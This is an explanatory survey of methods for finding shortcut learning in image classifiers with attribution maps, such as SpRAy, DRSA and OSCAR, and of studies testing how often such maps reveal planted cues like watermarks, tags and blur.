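### Splitting one decision into several heatmaps

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, bring the class back into the projection. They describe a layer by two lists. One, $a$, contains the activations. The other, $c$, contains each unit's relevance for the class score divided by its activation, which they can compute with LRP or several other attribution methods. The relevance of a direction $u$ in the layer is then

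$$R(u) = (u \cdot a)\,(u \cdot c)$$

Suppose $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (0, 2)$. The first unit has the larger activation, but its relevance is 3 × 0 = 0, while the second unit's is 1 × 2 = 2. PCA uses only $a$, so it gives more weight to the first unit. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance over many images of a class, so it gives more weight to the second.

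Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA with a version of the deletion test on 50 ImageNet classes. They kept one direction of a VGG-16 layer, computed the heatmap from it, and removed the highlighted patches. The area under the curve was 5.36 for PRCA, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction (lower is better). On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, PRCA scored 3.80 and PCA 3.89, which is well within the margin of error. Taking the class into account therefore helped much more on the VGG-16 than on the ResNet-18.

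A single relevant direction can still mix several reasons for a decision. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into groups of directions, called subspaces, and computes one heatmap for each. For a picture of a basketball game, four subspaces gave separate heatmaps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Under fairly mild assumptions, these heatmaps add up to the ordinary heatmap.

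To find the subspaces, DRSA gives extra weight to pictures in which a subspace is highly relevant, and rewards an even balance between subspaces. It does the latter by averaging the square roots of the subspaces' relevances and squaring the result, so relevances of 8 and 0 score 2, while 4 and 4 score 4. The algorithm starts from a random division and improves it in small steps. In the experiments, it used 500 training pictures per class, with activations from 20 positions in each picture.

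The team applied DRSA to VGG-16's "carton" class, where the network relies on a watermark in Chinese characters. One of the four heatmaps clearly picked out the watermark when it was prominent. The relevance of that heatmap's subspace separated images affected by the shortcut from the others with an AUROC of 0.909. Grouping whole heatmaps into four clusters, with the method described below, gave an AUROC of 0.842 for the best cluster.

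This example covers only one class, with a shortcut that researchers already knew about, and someone had to recognise the watermark in one of the four heatmaps. But the shortcut did affect the network's predictions. Pasting the watermark onto a quarter of the pictures from similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%, and subtracting the subspace's contribution from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 points.

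DRSA also makes it possible to compare images, because it gives each image one relevance value per subspace. In a study of six kinds of butterfly, Chormai and colleagues used three of these values as coordinates. Monarchs and admirals both had high values on an axis that corresponded to white dots, and each also had a separate axis for its own orange pattern. A person can check what the axes mean by looking at the heatmaps.

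### Grouping maps step by step

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares whole attribution maps. It computes a map for every picture of a class using LRP, then shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the values within each cell. This makes all the maps the same size and removes small differences in position. Lapuschkin and colleagues report much the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

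Four maps of 2 × 2 cells are enough to show the rest. The values of each map add up to 1 and run from the top left cell to the bottom right:

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The distance between two maps is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$ between A and B, the same between C and D, and $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$ between A and C.

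SpRAy links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of maps (about 7 for 1,000). With four maps, $k$ is 1, so there is one link between A and B and another between C and D. The program writes the links into a table $W$, which has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. With the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a second table $D$, it computes the normalised graph Laplacian:

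$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\, W\, D^{-1/2}$$

This matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups with no links between them. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups.

Real maps rarely separate so cleanly. If B and C were also linked, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Only one is now zero, but the largest jump, called the eigengap, still comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two loosely connected groups. The program then assigns each map to a group by clustering the eigenvectors, and a person looks at examples from each group.

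As an optional last step, t-SNE plots each map as a point on a plane. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the plot only to illustrate the groups, which come from the links.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane borders

The horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures with twenty classes of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small edge patterns in several areas of the picture and passes them to a linear model. For horses, the two had almost the same average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above the rest), 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

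The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. On pictures with the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest at the tag, which belonged to an online collection of horse pictures. The team thinks that dividing the picture into areas encouraged the Fisher vector classifier to learn what appears in a particular place, and that earlier training on ImageNet protected the deep network.

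Editing the pictures confirmed the suspicion that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the team removed the tag from a horse photograph, this classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These single-picture edits don't show what share of the horse detections depended on the tag. Across the test pictures, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses with the tag than of those without it. The deep network showed little difference, so the tagged horses were probably not just easier to recognise.

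SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps:

- maps that highlight a horse and rider;
- maps that highlight hurdles and other parts of a riding competition;
- maps that highlight the tag in upright pictures;
- maps that highlight the tag in wide pictures.

The deep network's maps formed one connected group, as did the photographs when the team clustered them without any maps. So the groups in the Fisher vector classifier's maps came from how that classifier used the photographs. The team also ranked all twenty classes by their second eigenvalue, which is small when a class contains well-separated groups. An auditor could use this ranking to decide which classes to check first. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" ranked first, followed by "boat", which it recognised by the water.

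The team already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, so their aeroplane result is better evidence that grouping can find something new. The deep network needs square pictures, so the software had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. SpRAy isolated a small group of aeroplane pictures whose maps highlighted the top and bottom borders. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting maps for all twenty classes.

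The team checked the finding by padding the pictures in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures, and random noise lowered it most. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score. The network had evidently learned to treat a smooth strip at the edge as evidence of an aeroplane, though not as its main evidence. A search for text would have missed this cue because it contains no writing.

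### Reading t-SNE and UMAP plots

Plots of this kind look like geographical maps, and it is tempting to read them that way. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into weights $p_{ij}$ that are large only for near neighbours. It then converts distances on the plot into weights $q_{ij}$ and moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Pulling two neighbours apart makes this sum much larger. For two points that are not neighbours, $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, so their exact distance on the plot has little effect on the sum. Two clumps on opposite sides of the plot may therefore be no more different than two that lie side by side. The size of a clump is not informative either, because t-SNE adjusts what counts as "near" to the density around each point. UMAP, a faster alternative, is also based on near neighbours and has similar problems.

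More seriously, both programs can show clumps where there are none. The user sets roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and with a low setting even random data can break into small clumps. A gradual change, such as from horses seen from the side to horses seen from the front, can appear as two separate clumps. The starting positions may also be random, so a second run can give a different arrangement.

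The close match between the coloured groups and the clumps in the SpRAy plots does not independently confirm the groups, because the team computed both the groups and the t-SNE distances from the same table of links. The comparison with the deep network is more convincing, because the same procedure applied to its maps gave one cloud. An auditor can make a similar check with any sound network for the same task, and should also repeat the plot with several settings and look at the original maps of neighbouring points.

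### When the same cue appears in different places

Two of SpRAy's four horse groups reflect the same shortcut. SpRAy compares only positions, and the tag ended up in different parts of the shrunken map in wide and upright pictures. In the example of the four small maps, if all four pictures had the same tag, at the top left in A and B and at the bottom right in C and D, SpRAy would still report two strategies. This splitting could hide a rare cue. If 40 of 200 pictures had a tag in a random corner, each group would contain only about ten of them.

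SpRAy can also make the opposite error. If the top left cell contains a tag in A and a bird's bill in B, the distance between the maps is still 0.14, so SpRAy groups the shortcut with the valid evidence. Hinns and Martens explain that position dominates because an attribution map contains no information about what lies under the bright pixels.

One solution is to compare what the network detected in the salient region. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, take the features from the last convolutional layer and average them over the picture, giving each cell the weight it has in a Grad-CAM map. If $F_i$ is the list of features in cell $i$ and the weights $M_i$ add up to 1, the picture is represented by

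$$F_M = \sum_i M_i F_i$$

Suppose the features are (1, 0, 0) at a tag, (0, 1, 0) at a bill and (0, 0, 1) elsewhere. Map A, with the tag at the top left, gives (0.7, 0, 0.3). Map C, with the tag at the bottom right, gives the same list, so the distance between them falls from 0.85 to zero. If map B's bright cell covers a bill, its list is (0, 0.6, 0.4) and its distance from A rises from 0.14 to 0.93. Both of SpRAy's errors disappear, at least when the network's features are this distinct.

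AttributionScanner next uses UMAP to project the lists onto a plane and divides the plane into groups called slices. For each slice, it generates a synthetic picture of the features its members share. When the user marks a slice as relying on valid or misleading evidence, the program uses that judgement to estimate the probability that nearby slices rely on the same kind of evidence.

Xuan and colleagues tried the system on a ResNet-50 that detected grey hair in photographs of celebrities with 98% accuracy. In some of the 50 slices, the heatmaps highlighted the mouth, the eyes or the background. Accuracy was only 72% in the slice where the network relied on the background. Users also found wrong labels in a slice to which the system had given a high probability of misleading evidence. Some of the people there who were labelled grey-haired, and whom the network seemed to have misclassified,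 did not have grey hair.

A second network learned to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by training on pictures in which 95% of the birds had the matching background. It was 86% accurate. In its worst slice, the network relied on water, and in another, land backgrounds led it to label many waterbirds as landbirds. In a slice of birds that looked very similar to each other, however, it relied on the birds themselves. The team then added noise to the regions that users had marked as misleading and retrained the network, and accuracy rose to 90%.

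The bird study cannot show that the system reveals an unknown shortcut, because the users knew the network was probably biased and pretended not to. Ten experts rated the system highly, but the team did not measure how many faults the experts found without it, or how many they would have reported in a sound network.

UMAP's problems also affect the slices, because the program forms them on the two-dimensional plane and spreads users' judgements according to the unreliable distances there. The program increases the number of slices until the original lists within each are similar enough. This prevents very mixed slices, but it can split one strategy across several slices, and it doesn't correct the distances between them. The team concedes that spreading judgements may fail when a network has many classes, because the network may then rely on valid evidence in slices that are far apart.

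### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens avoid the plane altogether. Their segment attribution tables use a second model to outline named parts of each picture. If $M$ is the set of pixels in a segment, its value is

$$\bar{R}_M = \left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} R_i\right|$$

The program ranks the segments within each picture and averages the ranks or the values over all the pictures, so a watermark counts the same in any corner. It averages the pixel values within a segment before taking the absolute value, which lets positive and negative pixels cancel out. This favours segments whose pixels have the same sign, but because the absolute value removes that sign, the table does not show whether a segment supports the class or counts against it.

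Hinns and Martens tested how common a cue must be before it appears in the tables. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, putting watermarks with varying text in random corners of some zebra pictures and changing the share of marked zebras between training sets. They then tested each network on clean pictures and on watermarked copies, and computed LRP maps for the watermarked copies.

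When at least 15% of the zebra training images had the watermark, the watermark ranked clearly among the most influential segments. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Beyond that, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 points. At 50 points, the network labelled every marked picture a zebra and every clean one a horse.

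So the tables changed before accuracy did. Hinns and Martens favour the interpretation that a network can learn a shortcut alongside valid evidence, so the watermark changes the class score without changing many predictions. But high attribution doesn't prove this, because watermarks also stood out in Clark and colleagues' networks that had never seen them in training. Comparing networks with each other, as this experiment does, helps rule out the possibility that the watermark stands out regardless of training. Measuring how much the class scores change when the watermark appears would settle the question more directly.

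The experiment was also easier than a real audit. Each picture had a list of twelve possible segments, and Hinns and Martens included "watermark" because they knew it was there. The segmentation model can work without a list, but it may then miss a faint mark or give it an unhelpful name. A tint or a blur has no outline, so it would not get a row of its own.

In another test, Hinns and Martens used photographs of actions that usually take place in a particular setting, such as climbing on rock. They compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures with other settings. Rock and water were generally less important to the second network, which suggests that the tables work for backgrounds that have names. Even so, the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six combinations of network and action that they show.

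### Comparing the network with a model of the suspected attribute

Some cues are invisible to people. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although doctors generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. In such cases, looking at groups of heatmaps is not much help. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, describe a method called OSCAR, which replaces the viewer's judgement with a comparison of three networks:

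- the network under test, which may, for instance, have learned to detect a disease from data in which most of the patients with the disease are men;
- a reference network, trained for the same task on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes;
- an attribute network, trained on the same balanced data to predict the patient's sex.

OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over the whole test set. This gives one ranking per network. If the network under test relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's more than the task itself can explain. The method measures this with a partial correlation. Write $t$, $b$ and $s$ for the rankings of the network under test, the balanced reference and the attribute network:

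$$\rho = \frac{r_{ts} - r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

Suppose the reference network's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the tested network's ranking and at 0.5 with the attribute network's. If the tested and attribute networks' rankings correlate at 0.3, their partial correlation is zero, because what they share with the reference network's ranking accounts for all of the 0.3. If they correlate at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.58, which would suggest a shortcut.

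The team applied this to classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex or gender as the suspected shortcut in each. They report that the correlations were higher when the attribute and label were more strongly linked in the training data, and were stable across training runs and ways of dividing the image. Weakening the regions that contributed most to the correlation improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

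OSCAR does not require anyone to see or name the cue, but someone has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it. The evidence is also indirect, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons. Because the method takes a median over all the images, it can miss a shortcut that affects a fifth of them, the weakness SpRAy was meant to overcome.

A more recent method from the same group addresses this last problem. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compute the partial correlation separately for every picture and divide it among the regions. They remove from two networks' rankings whatever the third explains, and standardise the remainders $z_1$ and $z_2$. With $n$ regions, the correlation is

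$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}$$

so the product for each region is its contribution. Comparing the network under test with the attribute network gives a shortcut map, and comparing it with the reference network gives a task map. The method keeps the positive contributions and groups pictures whose pairs of maps are similar. It can put each picture into one group, or let it belong to several to different degrees.

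These maps can mislead because two negative remainders have a positive product. If both networks rank a region much lower than expected, with remainders of −1.2 and −1, the product is +1.2, and the region looks like strong evidence of a shortcut even though neither network relies on it much. Achara and colleagues point this out and examine regions where both remainders are positive separately from those where both are negative.

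They tested the method with ResNets and vision transformers on five image collections: celebrities, waterbirds, chest radiographs, tissue slides and skin lesions. A single collection often contained several groups with different shortcut maps, error rates and mixes of people or backgrounds. A risk score based on group membership identified subsets that contained a large proportion of the test errors. The groups are therefore useful for deciding which images to inspect, but a high error rate in a group does not prove that the highlighted shortcut caused the errors.

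Achara and colleagues therefore intervened on the networks. Covering the regions in the task maps, or suppressing them inside the network, made classification substantially worse, so those regions contained evidence the networks needed. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced the differences in performance between subgroups. On most collections and networks, this worked best with maps computed for each group. The result supports the grouping, but the intervention changed both sets of regions at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the shortcut maps alone.

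Like SpRAy, the method compares positions on a fixed grid, so it suits radiographs and portraits, where the same body part is usually in the same place. In bird pictures, a branch that appears on the left in some images and on the right in others could again end up in two groups.

### Choosing a method for grouping

The methods differ most in what an auditor must already have:

| Method | What it groups or compares | What it needs besides the network and pictures | Cue that moves around |
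|---|---|---|---|
| DRSA | Relevance of parts of a layer | Pictures sorted by class; access to the layers | Can stay together |
| SpRAy | Positions of high attribution | Pictures sorted by class | Splits |
| AttributionScanner | Features in the salient region | Class labels to find weak slices; a user to judge them | Can stay together |
| Segment attribution tables | Average attribution of named segments | A segmentation model, usually with a list of names | Stays together if the model finds it |
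| OSCAR | Rankings of regions over the whole collection | Attribute labels and two extra networks | Blurs |
| Shortcut groups | Shortcut and task maps of each picture | Attribute labels and two extra networks | Can split |

An auditor without a particular suspicion should probably start with SpRAy, because it needs no second model and its eigenvalues indicate which classes to look at first. If the pictures vary in framing, it makes sense to group the features in the salient region as well, preferably before any projection onto a plane. Segment attribution tables are more useful once the auditor has a named candidate, since the tables can then show how often it matters. OSCAR and the shortcut groups require the most preparation and are worth it mainly when people cannot see the suspected attribute in the picture.

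## How often maps reveal a learned shortcut

Experiments with planted cues can show how many shortcuts maps miss, which discoveries like the horse tag do not. The more informative experiments also examine the maps of a network that has not learned a shortcut.

### Faults that show in the map and faults that show in the predictions

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested fifteen attribution methods on four faults: a shortcut, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and pictures unlike the training data. The shortcut was the background, which was sky for birds and bamboo forest for dogs. They compared each map with an ideal map that puts all its weight on the background. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, which square the gradients or take their variance, scored below 0.08.

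The team also tried a second ideal map, which weights the background using the map that the same method produces for that background with no animal in it. With this ideal map, all fifteen methods scored at least 0.78, and the variance method's score rose from 0.075 to 0.98. These high scores are hard to interpret because the comparison partly tests each method against its own output.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on these pictures can be highly accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the bird. A map that gives some weight to the bird may therefore be correct, and the "ideal" map, which gives it none, may be wrong. Still, the maps did give weight to the backgrounds, which predicted the network's answers.

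Maps were much less useful for detecting the other faults. Wrong labels hardly changed them, and resetting the upper layers left some methods' maps almost unchanged. To test unfamiliar pictures, the team compared maps of the same item of clothing from a network trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits. The maps looked fairly similar, with SSIM scores of 0.41 to 0.92, although for most methods the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. A viewer would probably recognise the outline of a shirt in both and not suspect a problem.

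Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for three of the five networks:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
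|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels, the one with a reset top layer and the one that received unfamiliar breeds mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A network that relies on a shortcut predicts correctly as long as the cue is present, so participants could detect the shortcut only from the map. Most noticed that this map did not highlight the part they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound network's. The team cautions that people who know dogs can easily judge the predictions, and might rely more on maps in a field they know less well.

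### When the auditor does not know the cue

The participants in that study saw pictures that contained the cue, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may have no such pictures. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this case on hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, knee radiographs sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

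The researchers first confirmed that the networks relied on the cue by adding it to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how many the network then reassigned to the cue's class. They classified a network as having the shortcut if it reassigned more than 85% of the pictures, and as sound if it reassigned less than 10% for every cue and class.

The table gives some of the results for hand radiographs, all as SSIM scores. The ideal map here highlights only the cue.

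| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: shortcut network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: sound network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: shortcut network and sound network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur present: shortcut network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
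| Blur absent: shortcut network and sound network | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The first row is the favourable case, in which the auditor knows about the tag and examines radiographs that have it. All four methods put considerable weight on the tag, and Guided Backpropagation seems to do best. But in the second row, maps from the sound network also resemble the ideal map, and Guided Backpropagation again scores highest. On the dog photographs, the gradient map of the sound network was even closer to the ideal (0.76) than that of the network with the shortcut (0.71), so an auditor who saw either map might blame the tag.

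These scores measure how similar maps are, not how many maps would mislead someone. SSIM also scores two equally dark patches as identical. The ideal map for a small tag is dark nearly everywhere, so a map can score fairly well just by being dark in the same places. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem in their watermark experiment by measuring the weight on the watermark directly, and they still found false alarms.

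In the third row, the auditor has only radiographs without the tag. A high score is bad for the auditor because it means the faulty network's maps look normal. Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.75 clearly supports the team's conclusion that maps do not conclusively reveal an unknown cue. The other three methods score below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so their maps did differ between the two networks. But two sound networks might also produce rather different maps, and the table does not include that comparison. An auditor also could not tell from a changed map of an untagged hand that a tag was the cause.

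### Why blur is harder than a tag

When the cue was blur, the methods performed poorly even when the experimenters knew the cue and gave the network images containing it. Their maps scored 0.13 to 0.21 against the ideal map for hands, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs.

Several things could explain the gap between tags and blur. A tag has sharp edges, which many methods emphasise, whereas blurring removes edges. With blur, the network may rely on the lack of fine detail, which has no particular location within the background. The measure may also exaggerate the gap, because the ideal map for blur is bright over a large area, so a mostly dark map no longer scores well. Another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur under a label that the paper does not define, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

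Segmenting the picture automatically does not solve the problem. When the team ran segmentation programs on pictures with the cues, the programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Telling people about the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also repeated their user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group that the network might rely on particular shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions:

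| Median rating from 1 to 5 | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No explanation led participants to reject the faulty network unless they had been told about shortcuts, and even then only TCAV did. Unlike an attribution map, TCAV takes example pictures of a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag, and measures how strongly a class score depends on that concept. It can therefore test for a shortcut directly, but only if the user thinks to check for that particular one.

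The SmoothGrad group rated the faulty network one point lower than the group that saw only predictions. This suggests the maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but their median rating of 3 was still the middle of the scale. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the rating further.

### How much of the map falls on the cue

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues leaves less doubt about what the network uses. They took pairs of bird species that classifiers easily confuse, collected 1,200 photographs per species from Flickr, and in effect relabeled each photograph by coin toss, so the birds no longer predicted the labels. They then altered a region of every photograph in one of the two new classes by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding pixel noise, or adding a watermark. A network could do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 ResNet-34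 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

The team measured what share of the attribution fell in the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

If the region covers 40% of the picture, a random map has a share of about 40% and an ideal one close to 100%. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions of this size, about halfway between random and ideal.

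An ideal of 100% may be too strict for some of the alterations, because a network might judge whether a region is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest of the picture, and pixels outside the region would then matter too. That reasoning doesn't apply to a watermark, yet the maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. A network can learn to choose the other class when the watermark is missing. The correct map for that decision highlights the empty place where the watermark could have been, but methods such as LIME can more easily hide a watermark than construct one. This may be part of the reason why Adebayo and colleagues learned so little from pictures without the cue.

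Making the alteration more conspicuous, for example with a larger font, helped consistently only when SHAP was applied to watermarked images. Zhou and colleagues point out that even there, SHAP improved as the cue became easier to see, whereas auditors need maps most for cues they would otherwise overlook.

Natural shortcuts usually coexist with valid evidence, so the team also ran 120 experiments in which the species predicted the new label to varying degrees. They used Shapley values to calculate how much credit the altered region should get for the network's accuracy. For example, if the birds alone allow at most 80% accuracy and the alteration allows 100%, the alteration adds 50 points to a guesser's 50% when counted first and at least 20 points when counted after the birds. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points, so the region should get at least 70% of the credit. For watermarks,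 the share SHAP gave the region fell as the birds became more informative, as expected, and the gradient stayed within the predicted range for pictures with the watermark. The team did not find this pattern for the other alterations.

They advise developers to test their chosen method before auditing a real network, by training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

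Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) judged SHAP more favourably in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, where they trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest radiographs. They added a cue to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the radiographs with the condition and to none of the others. The cue was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting edge that hid the lower part of the picture. The networks' AUROC on test pictures with the same cue rose with the percentage, reaching almost 1 at 100%.

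For each radiograph, the team calculated what fraction of the cue's pixels were among the top 10% of the map. If a tag has 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.8. They also checked whether the map changed when they added or removed the cue. Of the five methods they applied to a ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It was extremely good at finding the tag but worse at finding the bright lines, probably because the tag fitted inside one of the segments that SHAP hides and the lines did not. Attri-Net, a network designed to base its predictions on maps that people can inspect, gave the most balanced results. In the team's examples, only Attri-Net made the bright lines recognisable.

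Guided Backpropagation highlighted the cue about equally whether or not the training data had contained it. This would explain how it could both do best in the first row of Adebayo and colleagues' table and have the worst false alarms. However, Sun and colleagues included only radiographs whose predicted class changed when they added the cue, even when testing networks trained without it. The cue did affect those predictions, so highlighting it was not necessarily a mistake.

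The same selection makes the test easier than a real audit. Every picture contained a cue that decided the prediction, and an auditor who does not know the cue cannot pick out such pictures. The study therefore supports using SHAP to confirm reliance on a suspected tag, but it is much weaker evidence that SHAP would reveal an unsuspected shortcut.

### Maps in the right place from networks that fail

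The studies so far ask whether the map highlights the cue. In medicine, people often ask instead whether it highlights the organ a doctor would look at. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks with such maps also do better on new data. They compared ordinary training with methods that use an expert's outline of the relevant area:

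- GradMask penalises large gradients outside the outline.
- ActDiff compares the network's internal response to the full picture with its response to a copy whose pixels outside the outline are shuffled, and penalises the difference.
- Masked training uses only the shuffled copies.

On artificial pictures of crosses, with a small box in one corner as the shortcut, better maps did accompany higher accuracy. The team then tried two tasks with radiographs. In one, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection in training and from another in testing. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia cases in training had radiographs taken from one direction, front to back or back to front, and the test data reversed this. A network that relied on the collection or the direction would do badly on the test data.

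The table shows the AUROC and how much the brightest part of the gradient map overlaps with the expert's outline. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Task and training data | Training method | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, no shortcut | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Enlarged heart, shortcut | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Enlarged heart, shortcut | ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 |
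| Enlarged heart, shortcut | Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Pneumonia, no shortcut | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia, shortcut | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia, shortcut | GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia, shortcut | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

In the pneumonia results, higher map overlap did not always accompany better classification. GradMask's maps had the same overlap as the sound network's, although GradMask classified no better than guessing. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell slightly. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff's maps matched the outline better than the sound network's did, but ActDiff's AUROC was far lower.

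One likely reason is that a shortcut can lie inside the outline. Scanners in two hospitals may produce images with different contrast everywhere, including in the lungs, so a network can rely on that difference even when its map highlights the lungs. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and caution that they used small samples and large differences between training and test data.

With ordinary training, the network with the shortcut did have less overlap than the sound one in both tasks, and its average map gave more weight to the shoulders. An auditor could notice these differences by comparing the two networks. But an overlap of 0.40 would hardly raise suspicion on its own, because even a sound network for the same task reaches only 0.48.

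### Information that people cannot see

A map may contain evidence of a shortcut even if nobody can recognise it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* describes a test that replaces the human viewer with a program. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained the program on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind a map came from. Its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 means that the program did no better than guessing.

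This addresses a weakness of the SSIM comparisons, which have no obvious threshold for calling a method useless. The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise on every pixel. The attribution method was integrated gradients.

On one of the two picture collections, the program was often 100% accurate at identifying the networks with a shortcut. Pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes were the hardest, but the program still did clearly better than guessing on them. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps for these pictures. Accuracy was lower for noise than for the square and the stripe, which fits other evidence that diffuse cues are harder to detect.

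The maps therefore did contain some information about the shortcut in the case that Adebayo and colleagues found hopeless. Whether the shortcut was "unknown" is more debatable. The program did not need to see the cue in the picture, but it had learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on that cue. An auditor who has one network and does not suspect a particular shortcut has no such set to learn from. The result is more promising for shortcuts that recur, such as hospital tags. A laboratory could train a detector for each one and apply it to new networks of the same type, though nobody knows yet whether this would work on real photographs or radiographs.

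### The evidence on vision transformers

The studies by Adebayo, Zhou, Sun, Viviano and their colleagues used only or mainly convolutional networks. There is less evidence on vision transformers. The 2026 work on shortcut groups by Achara, Manickam and colleagues included them but did not measure how often a viewer would spot the shortcut in a map.

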